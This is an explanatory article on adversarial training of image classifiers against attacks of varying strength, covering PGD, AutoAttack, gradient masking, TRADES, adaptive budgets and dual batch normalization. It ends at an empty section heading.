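# Adversarial training that aligns features across attack strengths: can one model resist attacks of every size?

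## What is the strength of an attack, and how is a network trained to resist it?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist small changes that an attacker makes to its input to cause a mistake. Engineers normally train against changes of one fixed size. Feature-alignment methods extend this training so that a single network can resist changes of a range of sizes. Some of these methods adjust the network's features, the intermediate numbers it computes from an image, to suit the attack, while others train the features to stay the same under attack.

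An image classifier turns a picture's pixel values into one score per class and answers with the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier answer wrongly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a well-known case with GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of the ImageNet collection. They changed the pixel values by the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Nobody could see the difference, but the network changed its answer.

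Most experiments on the subject use smaller images because training against attacks is slow. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has digits from photographs of house fronts, at the same resolution. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

### The budget

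An attacker who may change anything can paint a truck over a cat, and the classifier is then right to answer "truck". A test of robustness therefore needs a limit on the change. The usual one applies to each pixel value separately. If x is the image and δ the list of numbers that the attacker adds to it, the allowed set for a budget ε is

S(ε) = { δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }.

The L∞ norm of the change is the largest |δᵢ|, so the condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compare this condition to a "maximum budget" for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels the attacker changes.

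Image files usually store each of a pixel's three colour values as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software divides these by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1, so budgets are usually written in steps of 1/255. At ε = 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, an attacker can change a stored value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must be a valid image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and the attacker can change all of them at once.

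Attack size can also be measured with other norms, such as L2, the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, and L0, the number of altered pixels. Their budgets are on different scales (the standard L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5), and a network that resists one kind of change may fail against another. No norm matches human perception exactly, and an L∞ limit doesn't describe what a real attacker would do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) still defends such limits because they are precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

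### Searching inside the budget

The budget fixes which changes an attacker may make, but the attacker still has to find a harmful one. Goodfellow and colleagues derived a quick way to do this from the case where a score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose there are n values, and their weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε·m·n. For a fixed budget ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, ε·n is about 96, so the shifts move the score as much as changing 96 pixel values of average weight from black to white.

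Real networks are not weighted sums, but they behave somewhat like them over short distances. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when a network with weights θ gives the correct class y a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses that information once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

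FGSM changes every input value by the full budget, in the direction that should increase the network's loss according to the gradient at the original input x. Its weakness is that the slope of the loss may change between x and the altered input.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. To train on CIFAR-10, they started each run from a random point in the allowed set and took seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Seven such steps could move a value 14/255 from where it started, so the projection is needed to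 keep it within the budget. An attacker can also repeat the run from several starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

Their test of one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist attacks, shows how much the search matters. The network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly (its clean accuracy). With the same budget of 8/255 for each attack, it classified 56.1% correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

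The literature uses "strength" for both the size of the perturbation budget ε and how hard the attacker searches within it. Mądry and colleagues describe PGD adversaries as "of different strength" when they vary ε, but they also call PGD a strong adversary compared with FGSM, which refers to the search. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses "attack strength" only for the number of iterations or queries, and holds it constant while the budget varies. In work on feature alignment, attack strength usually means ε, and the attacker's search effort is better called thoroughness. An attack can have a large budget and a crude search, such as a single FGSM step at 16/255, or a small budget and a thorough search, such as a thousand steps of PGD at 2/255. A claim of robustness to "strong" attacks therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of strength was tested.

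### Training as a contest

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the learning process. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S(ε) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner problem, the maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change to an image that most increases the current network's loss. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images and labels (the E in the formula). In practice, the trainer takes a small batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats the process on the next batch with the updated weights. If the loss is small for every δ in S(ε), no attack within that budget can succeed, whatever its method, but training does not guarantee this because PGD only approximates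 the inner maximum.

Adversarial training can fail if the inner search is too crude. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with large budgets, the networks learned to handle only that narrow set of images and did not resist PGD. They trained the CIFAR-10 network described above with PGD in the inner loop.

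Many later methods also train on some clean images. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the common form of the loss as (1 − λ) times the loss on clean images plus λ times the loss on attacked ones. The trainer normally fixes both λ and the attack size ε before training, and fixing ε means the network is trained for only one attack size.

### Accuracy as a curve

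Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. For a fixed classifier, its true value can only stay level or fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, and more. For example, S(4/255) lies wholly inside S(8/255), so the worst attack at 8/255 is at least as harmful as the worst at 4/255.

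The same point follows from looking at images one by one. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong about x, with d(x) = 0 if it is wrong already. Then

R(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε.

Suppose a test set has three images whose smallest harmful changes are 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255. True robust accuracy is 100% at a budget of 2/255, two thirds at 4/255, one third at 8/255 and zero at 12/255. Plotting accuracy against budget gives the robustness-perturbation curve, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define formally in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They argue that one point on the curve is a poor summary of a model, since the curves of two models can cross. In their L∞ tests, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking when the budget varied. The curve is therefore the natural result to report for a method meant to work at many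 budgets.

Nobody can compute R(ε) exactly for a large network. An attack may find a harmful change of size 7 and miss one of size 5, so measured accuracy is at or above the true accuracy. If measured accuracy rises with the budget, the attack has failed somewhere. Carlini and colleagues recommend this basic check, and also extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. The rule that accuracy cannot rise with the budget assumes a fixed classifier, and a network that takes the expected budget as an extra input is in effect a different classifier at each setting.

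### Gradient masking

A defence can spoil the gradients that an attacker relies on, a failure called gradient masking. Measured accuracy can then be far higher than true accuracy. Harmful changes still exist within the budget, but the gradient no longer leads to them, so the network looks robust when tested only with gradient attacks at the usual settings.

Multiplying a network's scores by a constant can be enough to make PGD fail. If all the scores become a thousand times larger, the network's answers don't change, because the order of the scores stays the same. But the probability it assigns to its preferred class rises so close to 1 that the gradient of the standard loss (cross-entropy) rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found almost exactly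 this in a published CIFAR-10 model, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD worked again once they divided the scores by a constant.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, usually written C&W, avoids much of the trouble by working on the scores before their conversion into probabilities. In its simplest form the attacker raises the quantity

(highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class),

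which turns positive exactly when the classifier errs. The original attack steers the image towards a particular wrong class and looks for the smallest change that gets there, by minimising the size of δ plus a constant c times a penalty for not having reached that class; a binary search sets c. With it they found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks protected by defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Later tables often use the label C&W for something simpler, namely PGD with the score gap as its loss. Mądry and colleagues ran that version for 30 steps on their CIFAR-10 network and measured 46.8%, close to ordinary PGD.

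AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of score gaps, which does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On the public version of Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 44.28% under the best single attack and 44.04% under all four. Using a variety of attacks mattered more on other models, one of which kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under the full set. Across 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack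 gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

Small differences in training can open a gap between a network's accuracy under PGD and its accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network on equal parts of clean images and images attacked at 8/255. Its accuracy was 49.75% under ten steps of PGD, which would look respectable on its own, but 7.03% under AutoAttack.

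AutoAttack does not settle every dispute either. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. Scionis and colleagues used larger, adjustable sets of attacks and matched or beat it on 10 of 13 L∞ test models, but on all 13 AutoAttack caused at least 98% of the accuracy loss, summed over the whole curve, that their full pool of attacks could cause. Those were established kinds of model. For a new defence, Carlini and colleagues insist on an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defence in order to break it. Even without a specially designed attack, a gradient-free search that succeeds where gradient attacks fail is a warning sign that masking is likely.

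### Batch normalization

Much of the work on aligning features concerns one standard component of image networks, the batch-normalization (BN) layer. It rescales each channel of features (the outputs of one learned filter across the image) according to

x̂ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β,

where x is now a feature value rather than an image. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are statistics. During training the layer computes them from the current batch and also keeps a running average, which it uses unchanged at test time. The scale γ and shift β are learned parameters, which training adjusts in the same way as the network's other weights.

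If a channel has a stored mean of 2, a stored standard deviation of 0.5, γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, a feature value of 3 lies two standard deviations above the mean and comes out as 3.5. If an attack pushes that feature up to 3.5, it comes out as 5, because the layer still subtracts the stored mean. The stored statistics describe the training images, and γ and β adapt features standardised with those statistics for the later layers. Some designs therefore use separate BN layers for clean and attacked images, which is called dual BN.

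## Why does a network trained at one strength do worse at others?

The objective of adversarial training has only one budget, ε. It excludes changes even slightly larger than ε, so training does nothing directly to make the network resist them.

The loss at ε is an upper bound on the loss at any smaller budget, because an attacker with the larger budget can make every change that one with the smaller budget can. Training at 8/255 therefore lowers a bound on the loss at 4/255, but the weights that minimize this bound usually don't minimize the loss at 4/255.

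Suppose a trainer must choose between two classifiers for three images. Classifier A gets every image right until an attack changes it by 3/255. Classifier B gets the first image wrong even without an attack, but gets the other two right until the change reaches 9/255. At an attack strength of 2/255, A gets three images right and B gets two. At 8/255, A gets none right and B still gets two. A trainer who counts errors at 8/255 will choose B, even though A would classify the first image correctly under a weaker attack.

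*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) shows a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird that a change of 8/255 can turn into something that looks like a deer. A network that labels every image within that budget as a bird will misclassify real deer that look similar. A large budget requires the network to give the same label throughout a wide region around each image, so it loses some of the fine distinctions between similar classes.

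### Five training budgets, five test budgets

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured how closely a model is tied to its training budget. They trained five CIFAR-10 models with the same design, an 18-layer network called ResNet-18, at budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They then tested each model at all five budgets with PGD-20. The results, in percent, were:

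| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

The model trained at 1/255 classifies 93.09% of clean images correctly but only 20.50% of images attacked at 8/255. The model trained at 8/255 classifies 84.07% of clean images correctly and 43.10% at 8/255. At every test strength except 4/255, the most accurate model is the one trained at that strength. At 4/255, the model trained at 8/255 is ahead by 0.20 points, but Hou and Liu don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so a gap that small could be chance.

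They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 (images like those of CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet, and with a much wider network, WideResNet-28-10, which makes 30 columns in all. The matched model does best in all but six, where the model trained at the next larger budget beats it by at most 1.59 points.

If large attacks occur, training at too small a budget also does more harm than training at too large a one. Against 2/255 attacks, the model trained at 8/255 is 3.46 points behind the matched model, but against 8/255 attacks, the model trained at 2/255 is 14.42 points behind. A wider network does not remove the problem. WideResNet-28-10 trained at 1/255 has a higher clean accuracy than ResNet-18 trained the same way (94.67%), but its accuracy falls to 14.12% against 8/255 attacks.

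AutoAttack lowers most of the accuracies without changing the pattern. At 8/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 is 7.12% accurate and the one trained at 8/255 is 31.29% accurate. At 2/255, the model trained at 8/255 is now 6.93 points behind the one trained at 2/255. The fall from 43.10% under PGD-20 to 31.29% under AutoAttack is large for ordinary adversarial training; Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost only about two points. PGD-20 overstates the robustness of Hou and Liu's models, and differences of a point or less in the table mean little.

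Durgule, an independent researcher, found a similar asymmetry at much larger budgets in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). The study trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 (about 26/255 and 51/255). The model trained at 0.1 scored 72.98% at that budget and 8.35% at 0.2. The model trained at 0.2 scored 75.26% at 0.1 and 68.24% at 0.2, beating the other model at both budgets. Its clean accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. These results come from one network on an easy dataset, where training at a larger budget lowers accuracy only slightly.

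On CIFAR-10, accuracy declines gradually as attacks grow past the strength used in training. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a network trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 45.94% at 9/255, 30.32% at 13/255 and 16.96% at 17/255.

Hou and Liu also average each model's accuracy over the five test budgets. The model trained at 4/255 has the highest average of the five, 70.62%, and the one trained at 8/255 has 69.79%. Someone who knew the size of each attack in advance and picked the matching model would average 73.96%. The average favours models that do well on clean and lightly attacked images, because three of the five test budgets are 2/255 or less.

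### The price of a large training budget

Since training at too small a budget is the worse mistake, a simple approach would be to train at the largest expected budget. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 with several fast methods, which take only one or a few gradient steps per image instead of a full PGD run. One of them, N-FGSM, adds strong random noise to the image before a single FGSM step. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10, which they apparently ran at each model's own training budget.

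| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |
| MultiGrad | 87.56 / 66.49 | 80.62 / 43.33 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |

With N-FGSM, clean accuracy falls by 26 points between the smallest training budget and the largest, 16/255. The network trained at 16/255 classifies 61.20% of unaltered images correctly, while the network trained at 4/255 classifies 66.44% correctly even under attack at 4/255. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the network trained at 16/255 must do worse than the one trained at 4/255 at every attack budget up to 4/255.

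The same loss of accuracy appears on full-size photographs. Balaji and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet at 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 50.99%, compared with 75.80% for ordinary training. Under a 1,000-step PGD attack, it scored 50.89% at 4/255 and 49.11% at 8/255, so nearly all its errors at these strengths were ones it also made on clean images. The attacker had to steer each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so these robust accuracies are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures above.

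If the training attacks are too strong, the network can no longer learn the task. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports that training at 40/255 collapses with a version of ResNet-18 but still works with a much wider network. The largest usable training strength therefore depends on the network's capacity, roughly how complicated a function its weights can represent.

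### Catastrophic overfitting

The zero in the MultiGrad row has another cause, catastrophic overfitting. Fast methods are prone to this failure, in which accuracy under PGD drops to almost nothing within a few passes through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and can exceed clean accuracy. A trainer who checks only FGSM will therefore think the model has improved.

Training with plain FGSM shows most clearly how this happens. FGSM's single step always covers the full distance ε, so the network can lower its training loss by correcting its answers only near the points where the step lands, while leaving the space between those points and the original image unprotected. Further training does not repair this weakness because FGSM skips over the unprotected region. Some attacked images even have a lower loss than the clean originals. PGD still finds the harmful changes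 that FGSM misses.

Teymourian and colleagues call the resulting dependence on one step size "epsilon overfitting". Their FGSM-trained network has 38.17% accuracy under FGSM at 3/255 and 91.33% at 5/255. This rise means that the attack is failing at 5/255. Accuracy under PGD is only 0.19% and 0.04% at the same two budgets, which confirms the failure. This network depends far more on one attack size than those in Hou and Liu's table, which lose accuracy steadily as the attack grows.

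A larger training budget raises the risk of collapse because the loss has more room to rise and fall within a longer step. MultiGrad works at budgets up to 12/255 but collapses at 16/255. ATAS scores 12.08% at 12/255 with a spread of ±9.60, which suggests that only some of its runs collapsed.

The remedy in SORA is to vary the size of the step and to shorten it when the loss surface bends. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the start of the step, g′ the gradient at its end, and p = sign(g). The method estimates the best step size as

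α* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁) ),

where α₀ is a small constant and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the loss rises in a straight line, g′ equals g, the fraction pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is 1, and the method uses the largest permitted step, α_max. If the gradient has weakened or changed direction, the fraction is lower and the step gets shorter. SORA then draws a separate step for each pixel value at random between 0 and α*. It takes the gradients from the previous batch, which training has already computed, so the estimate costs almost nothing.

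On PathMNIST, a set of images of bowel tissue on which fast methods often collapse, removing SORA's adaptive step size cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA almost always used the largest step, so the step size rarely adapted. SORA prevents the collapse, but its clean accuracy still falls by 20 points as the budget rises from 4/255 to 16/255. At 16/255, it has higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM but lower accuracy under attack.

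### TRADES: a separate weight for stability

Another approach keeps the training budget and changes the loss. TRADES, a widely used method from 2019, splits the loss into a term for accuracy on clean images and a term for stability under attack:

L(θ, x, y) + w · max over δ in S(ε) of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The attacker looks for the change to the image that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the clean image, and training then reduces that difference. The correct label appears only in the clean term. Setting w = 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger w makes the network's answers more stable but lowers its accuracy on clean images.

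Hou and Liu compared two settings of w with plain adversarial training and with a network trained at random budgets. All used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the test was again PGD-20. For each test budget, the first row uses the model from their earlier experiment that was trained at that budget.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five matched models | 95.09 | 86.80 | 79.28 | 65.51 | 43.10 | 73.96 |
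| Fixed 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 69.79 |
| TRADES, w = 2.0 | 81.92 | 78.00 | 73.51 | 62.89 | 41.50 | 67.56 |
| TRADES, w = 0.2 | 91.49 | 62.74 | 27.58 | 10.27 | 3.31 | 39.08 |
| Random budget | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 | 71.23 |

Reducing w from 2.0 to 0.2 raises accuracy on clean images by almost ten points but removes nearly all resistance to attacks at 8/255. With w = 2.0, TRADES does worse than plain training at every test budget. Two settings are too few to show TRADES at its best, and Teymourian and colleagues got a more favourable result. Compared with their network trained by PGD at 8/255, their TRADES network was 1.45 points worse at 3/255, level at 9/255 and 3.09 points better at 17/255. Its accuracy started lower but fell more slowly as the attack grew.

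A trainer can get much of the effect of w by changing ε. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that raising the training budget 10% or 20% above the test budget of 8/255 let plain adversarial training close the gap to TRADES, especially when training data were scarce. TRADES makes the balance between clean and robust accuracy easier to set, but its stability term still uses a single budget, and each trained network has a single balance.

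### Drawing the budget at random

If the trouble comes from training at a single ε, the trainer can draw a new one each time:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_ε [ max over δ in S(ε) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The second E averages over budgets. Training this way brought average accuracy to 71.23% in Hou and Liu's test, compared with 69.79% for a fixed budget of 8/255. The gain over the best fixed budget, 4/255, was only 0.61 percentage points.

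Compared with the matched models, the random-budget network is 1.50 points better at 4/255 and less than a point worse at 2/255. It does worse at the ends of the range, by 7.50 points on clean images and 3.89 points at 8/255. This is because training averages over all the budgets with one set of weights, so a gain at 8/255 can offset a loss on clean images, and the result is a compromise. Drawing small budgets more often will shift the compromise towards clean accuracy, but both ends will not improve together unless the network has spare capacity.

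Simply combining several networks doesn't help either. In Hou and Liu's comparison, an ensemble with five times as many parameters as one ResNet-18 averaged 65.14%, less than any of their four single networks trained at a fixed budget above zero. Their own method also trains at random budgets, but supplies the expected attack budget to the network.

### A budget for each image

Balaji and colleagues argue that a fixed budget does harm because images differ in how much perturbation they can tolerate. A budget of 8/255 is too large for a bird that closely resembles a deer, but if the class of a picture is unmistakable, the network could learn to resist more. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) supports this idea with a theorem showing that gradient attacks with the same budget raise the loss more on images whose clean loss is already high.

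Instance-adaptive adversarial training, the method of Balaji and colleagues, gives each training image i its own budget εᵢ and adjusts it on every pass through the data:

- It attacks the image with a budget slightly above the current εᵢ. If the network still answers correctly, the budget rises.
- If the larger attack succeeds, it tries the current εᵢ, and keeps that value if the network answers correctly.
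- If this attack succeeds too, the budget falls by the same small amount.

The method then averages the result with the previous value so budgets change smoothly. Training begins with about ten passes using the same budget for every image, because an untrained network misclassifies most images and their individual budgets would shrink immediately. If the network misclassifies an image even without an attack, it trains on the clean image.

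On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 83.20% to 87.26%, while accuracy under a thousand steps of PGD at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. A wider network gained on both measures but lost 4.57 points against transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the images on a separately trained copy of the network. Balaji and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which appeared a year later, so the evidence for the CIFAR-10 robustness gains comes only from PGD.

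In their ImageNet tests, individual budgets improved accuracy on clean images and against smaller attacks but reduced it against larger ones. A ResNet-50 trained with adaptive budgets beat one trained at a fixed 16/255 by 11.72 points on clean images and by 5.52 points against attacks of 8/255. It was 4.81 points behind at 12/255 and 13.10 points behind at 16/255 (22.72% against 35.82%). The method had assigned smaller budgets to many images and so gave up some protection against large attacks. The budget εᵢ describes how much change an image can tolerate during training, but it doesn't predict how much an attacker will change a new image.

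Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) works directly with d(x), the size of the smallest harmful change to an image. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) gives its objective as

min over θ of { Σ over correct images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ over misclassified images of L(θ, x, y) }.

For a correctly classified image, the first term falls as the smallest harmful change grows, reaches zero at d_max, and stays there. The second term, weighted by β, trains the network on images it still gets wrong. MMA approximates d(x) by running PGD and then searching along a line for the point where the network's answer changes. The formula has no single ε, but the trainer still has to choose d_max, which limits the attack sizes the network is trained to resist.

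According to Yu and colleagues, customized adversarial training (2020), like MMA and the method of Balaji and colleagues, stops an attack during training once the network misclassifies the image. Images near the boundary between two classes therefore receive smaller changes than images far from it, even when all share the same upper limit.

### Limiting the loss instead of the change

Yu and colleagues point to a different weakness of a fixed ε. As a network becomes more robust during training, attacks within the same budget raise its loss less and less. They argue that training then favours defence against small attacks at the expense of large ones. This leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images gets worse late in training. Accuracy declines more slowly than in catastrophic overfitting, and the problem also affects training with full PGD. They compared the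 best network saved during a run with the last one, and the last was slightly better against small attacks but much worse against large ones.

Their method, Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training, fixes the loss that an attacked image must reach and lets the budget vary:

δ = argmin L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to L(θ, x + δ, y) ≥ ρ.

The threshold ρ sets how badly the network must do on each training image. With cross-entropy, for example, a loss of 1 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 37%. The formula selects the change with the lowest loss among those that reach the threshold, so the training images are only as difficult as the threshold requires.

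The search begins with a budget of zero. If the clean image already has a loss of at least ρ, it goes into training unchanged. Otherwise the method raises the budget slightly, runs several steps of PGD, and repeats this until the loss reaches ρ or the budget reaches a maximum. Early in training, many images need little or no change. Later, reaching the same loss requires larger changes, so the budget grows with the network's robustness.

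The threshold also controls how steeply accuracy falls as attacks get larger. Yu and colleagues measure this by dividing the drop from clean accuracy at each test budget by that budget, then averaging. At a fixed training budget of 8/255, they found that accuracy fell more steeply in networks with more capacity, so the same ε produces different curves in different networks. Choosing ρ rather than ε is meant to keep the slope steady. In the journal version, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that the method substantially improves robustness over standard adversarial training.

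The trainer still has to choose one number, ρ, in advance. If ρ is zero or less, the method is ordinary training on clean images. If ρ is very high, every image receives the strongest attack within the maximum budget, as in standard adversarial training. Values in between give other compromises between clean accuracy and resistance to large attacks. Whatever the value, the finished network processes every image with the same set of weights, whether the image is clean or carries the largest change an attacker may make.

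## How do a network's features change as the attack grows?

The alternative is a network that processes an image differently depending on the size of the attack. This would be easiest if the features changed in a regular way as the attack grew. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported such a pattern in *Adaptive Feature Alignment for Adversarial Training* and based their method, adaptive feature alignment (AFA), on it.

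The researchers trained a 28-layer Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, attacked the test images at several budgets, and recorded the mean and variance of each channel in one intermediate layer. As the attack budget ε rose, these statistics changed smoothly and in one direction. They concluded that mixing features from a weak and a strong attack can approximate the features at any strength in between. AFA therefore blends the outputs of two batch-normalization layers.

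The evidence is a single plot. The journal version, *Adaptive feature alignment for adversarial training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), adds that the attack was FGSM. It doesn't name the layer, say which set of BN parameters the images went through, or measure how closely the channels follow the trend.

The choice of FGSM makes a smooth drift likely from the start. Because FGSM takes a single step, attacks of different sizes move the image along the same straight line, x + ε·s, where s is the list of gradient signs. Let h(x) be a feature value and k(x) its slope along that line. Over a short distance,

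h(x + ε·s) ≈ h(x) + ε·k(x).

Averaging over the test images gives

mean(ε) ≈ mean(0) + ε · (average of k),

variance(ε) ≈ variance(0) + 2ε · Cov(h, k) + ε² · Var(k).

While ε is small, the channel means of almost any network will drift steadily in one direction. The variance is less predictable because it can fall before it rises if the covariance is negative. PGD images at different budgets may not lie on one line, and the journal version reports the drift only for FGSM.

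### Two domains

AFA builds on the older idea that clean and attacked images belong to two domains, or populations with different statistics. Xie and Yuille proposed this in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) to explain a puzzling result on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-152, a very deep network, on attacks of strength 16/255 and tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images scored 20.9%, while one trained only on attacked images scored 39.2%.

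Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalization. If a channel has a mean of 2 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, a layer that sees an equal mixture will store a mean of 2.5, which is wrong for both. Their remedy was dual BN, which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, had introduced in a training method called AdvProp. Every BN layer gets a second copy, and each training step runs as follows:

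1. The trainer takes a batch of clean images and attacks them, with the network switched to the second set of BN layers.
2. The clean batch passes through the network with the first set, which computes its means and standard deviations from clean images alone.
3. The attacked batch passes through with the second set, which computes its own.
4. The trainer adds the two losses and updates the weights. The convolution filters learn from both batches, while each set of BN layers learns its scale γ and shift β from only one.

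At test time, someone has to choose which set to use. AdvProp uses attacked images only to improve accuracy on clean ones, so it discards the second set after training. It raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet network, from 84.5% to 85.2%.

When Xie and Yuille used the BN layers for attacked images, their network scored 38.3% under attack, close to the score of the network trained without clean images, and 64.4% on clean images. With the BN layers for clean images, it scored 79.3% on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% from ordinary training. One network could perform like either of two specialised ones, but only if the user knew whether an image had been attacked.

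Two further results seemed to confirm the explanation. Xie and Yuille plotted the stored statistics of 20 randomly chosen channels and found that they differed clearly between clean and attacked images, with larger means and variances for the attacked ones. They also replaced BN with group normalization, which computes statistics separately for each image and so cannot mix the two populations. Trained on the same mixture, that network reached 39.0% accuracy under attack.

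They noticed an exception at 8/255, where a network with ordinary BN stayed robust even when they trained it on the mixture. They suggested that a smaller attack leaves a smaller gap between the domains. Xie and colleagues had also proposed using more than two sets of BN layers, one for each source of training images. AFA combines these two ideas by treating each attack strength as a separate domain.

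Adjusting normalization can make robust filters more useful on clean images, but it did not make ordinary filters robust in Xie and Yuille's experiments. They took a network trained only on attacked images and retrained just its BN layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they retrained the BN layers of an ordinary network on attacked images, its accuracy under attack was 0%.

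### One network or several

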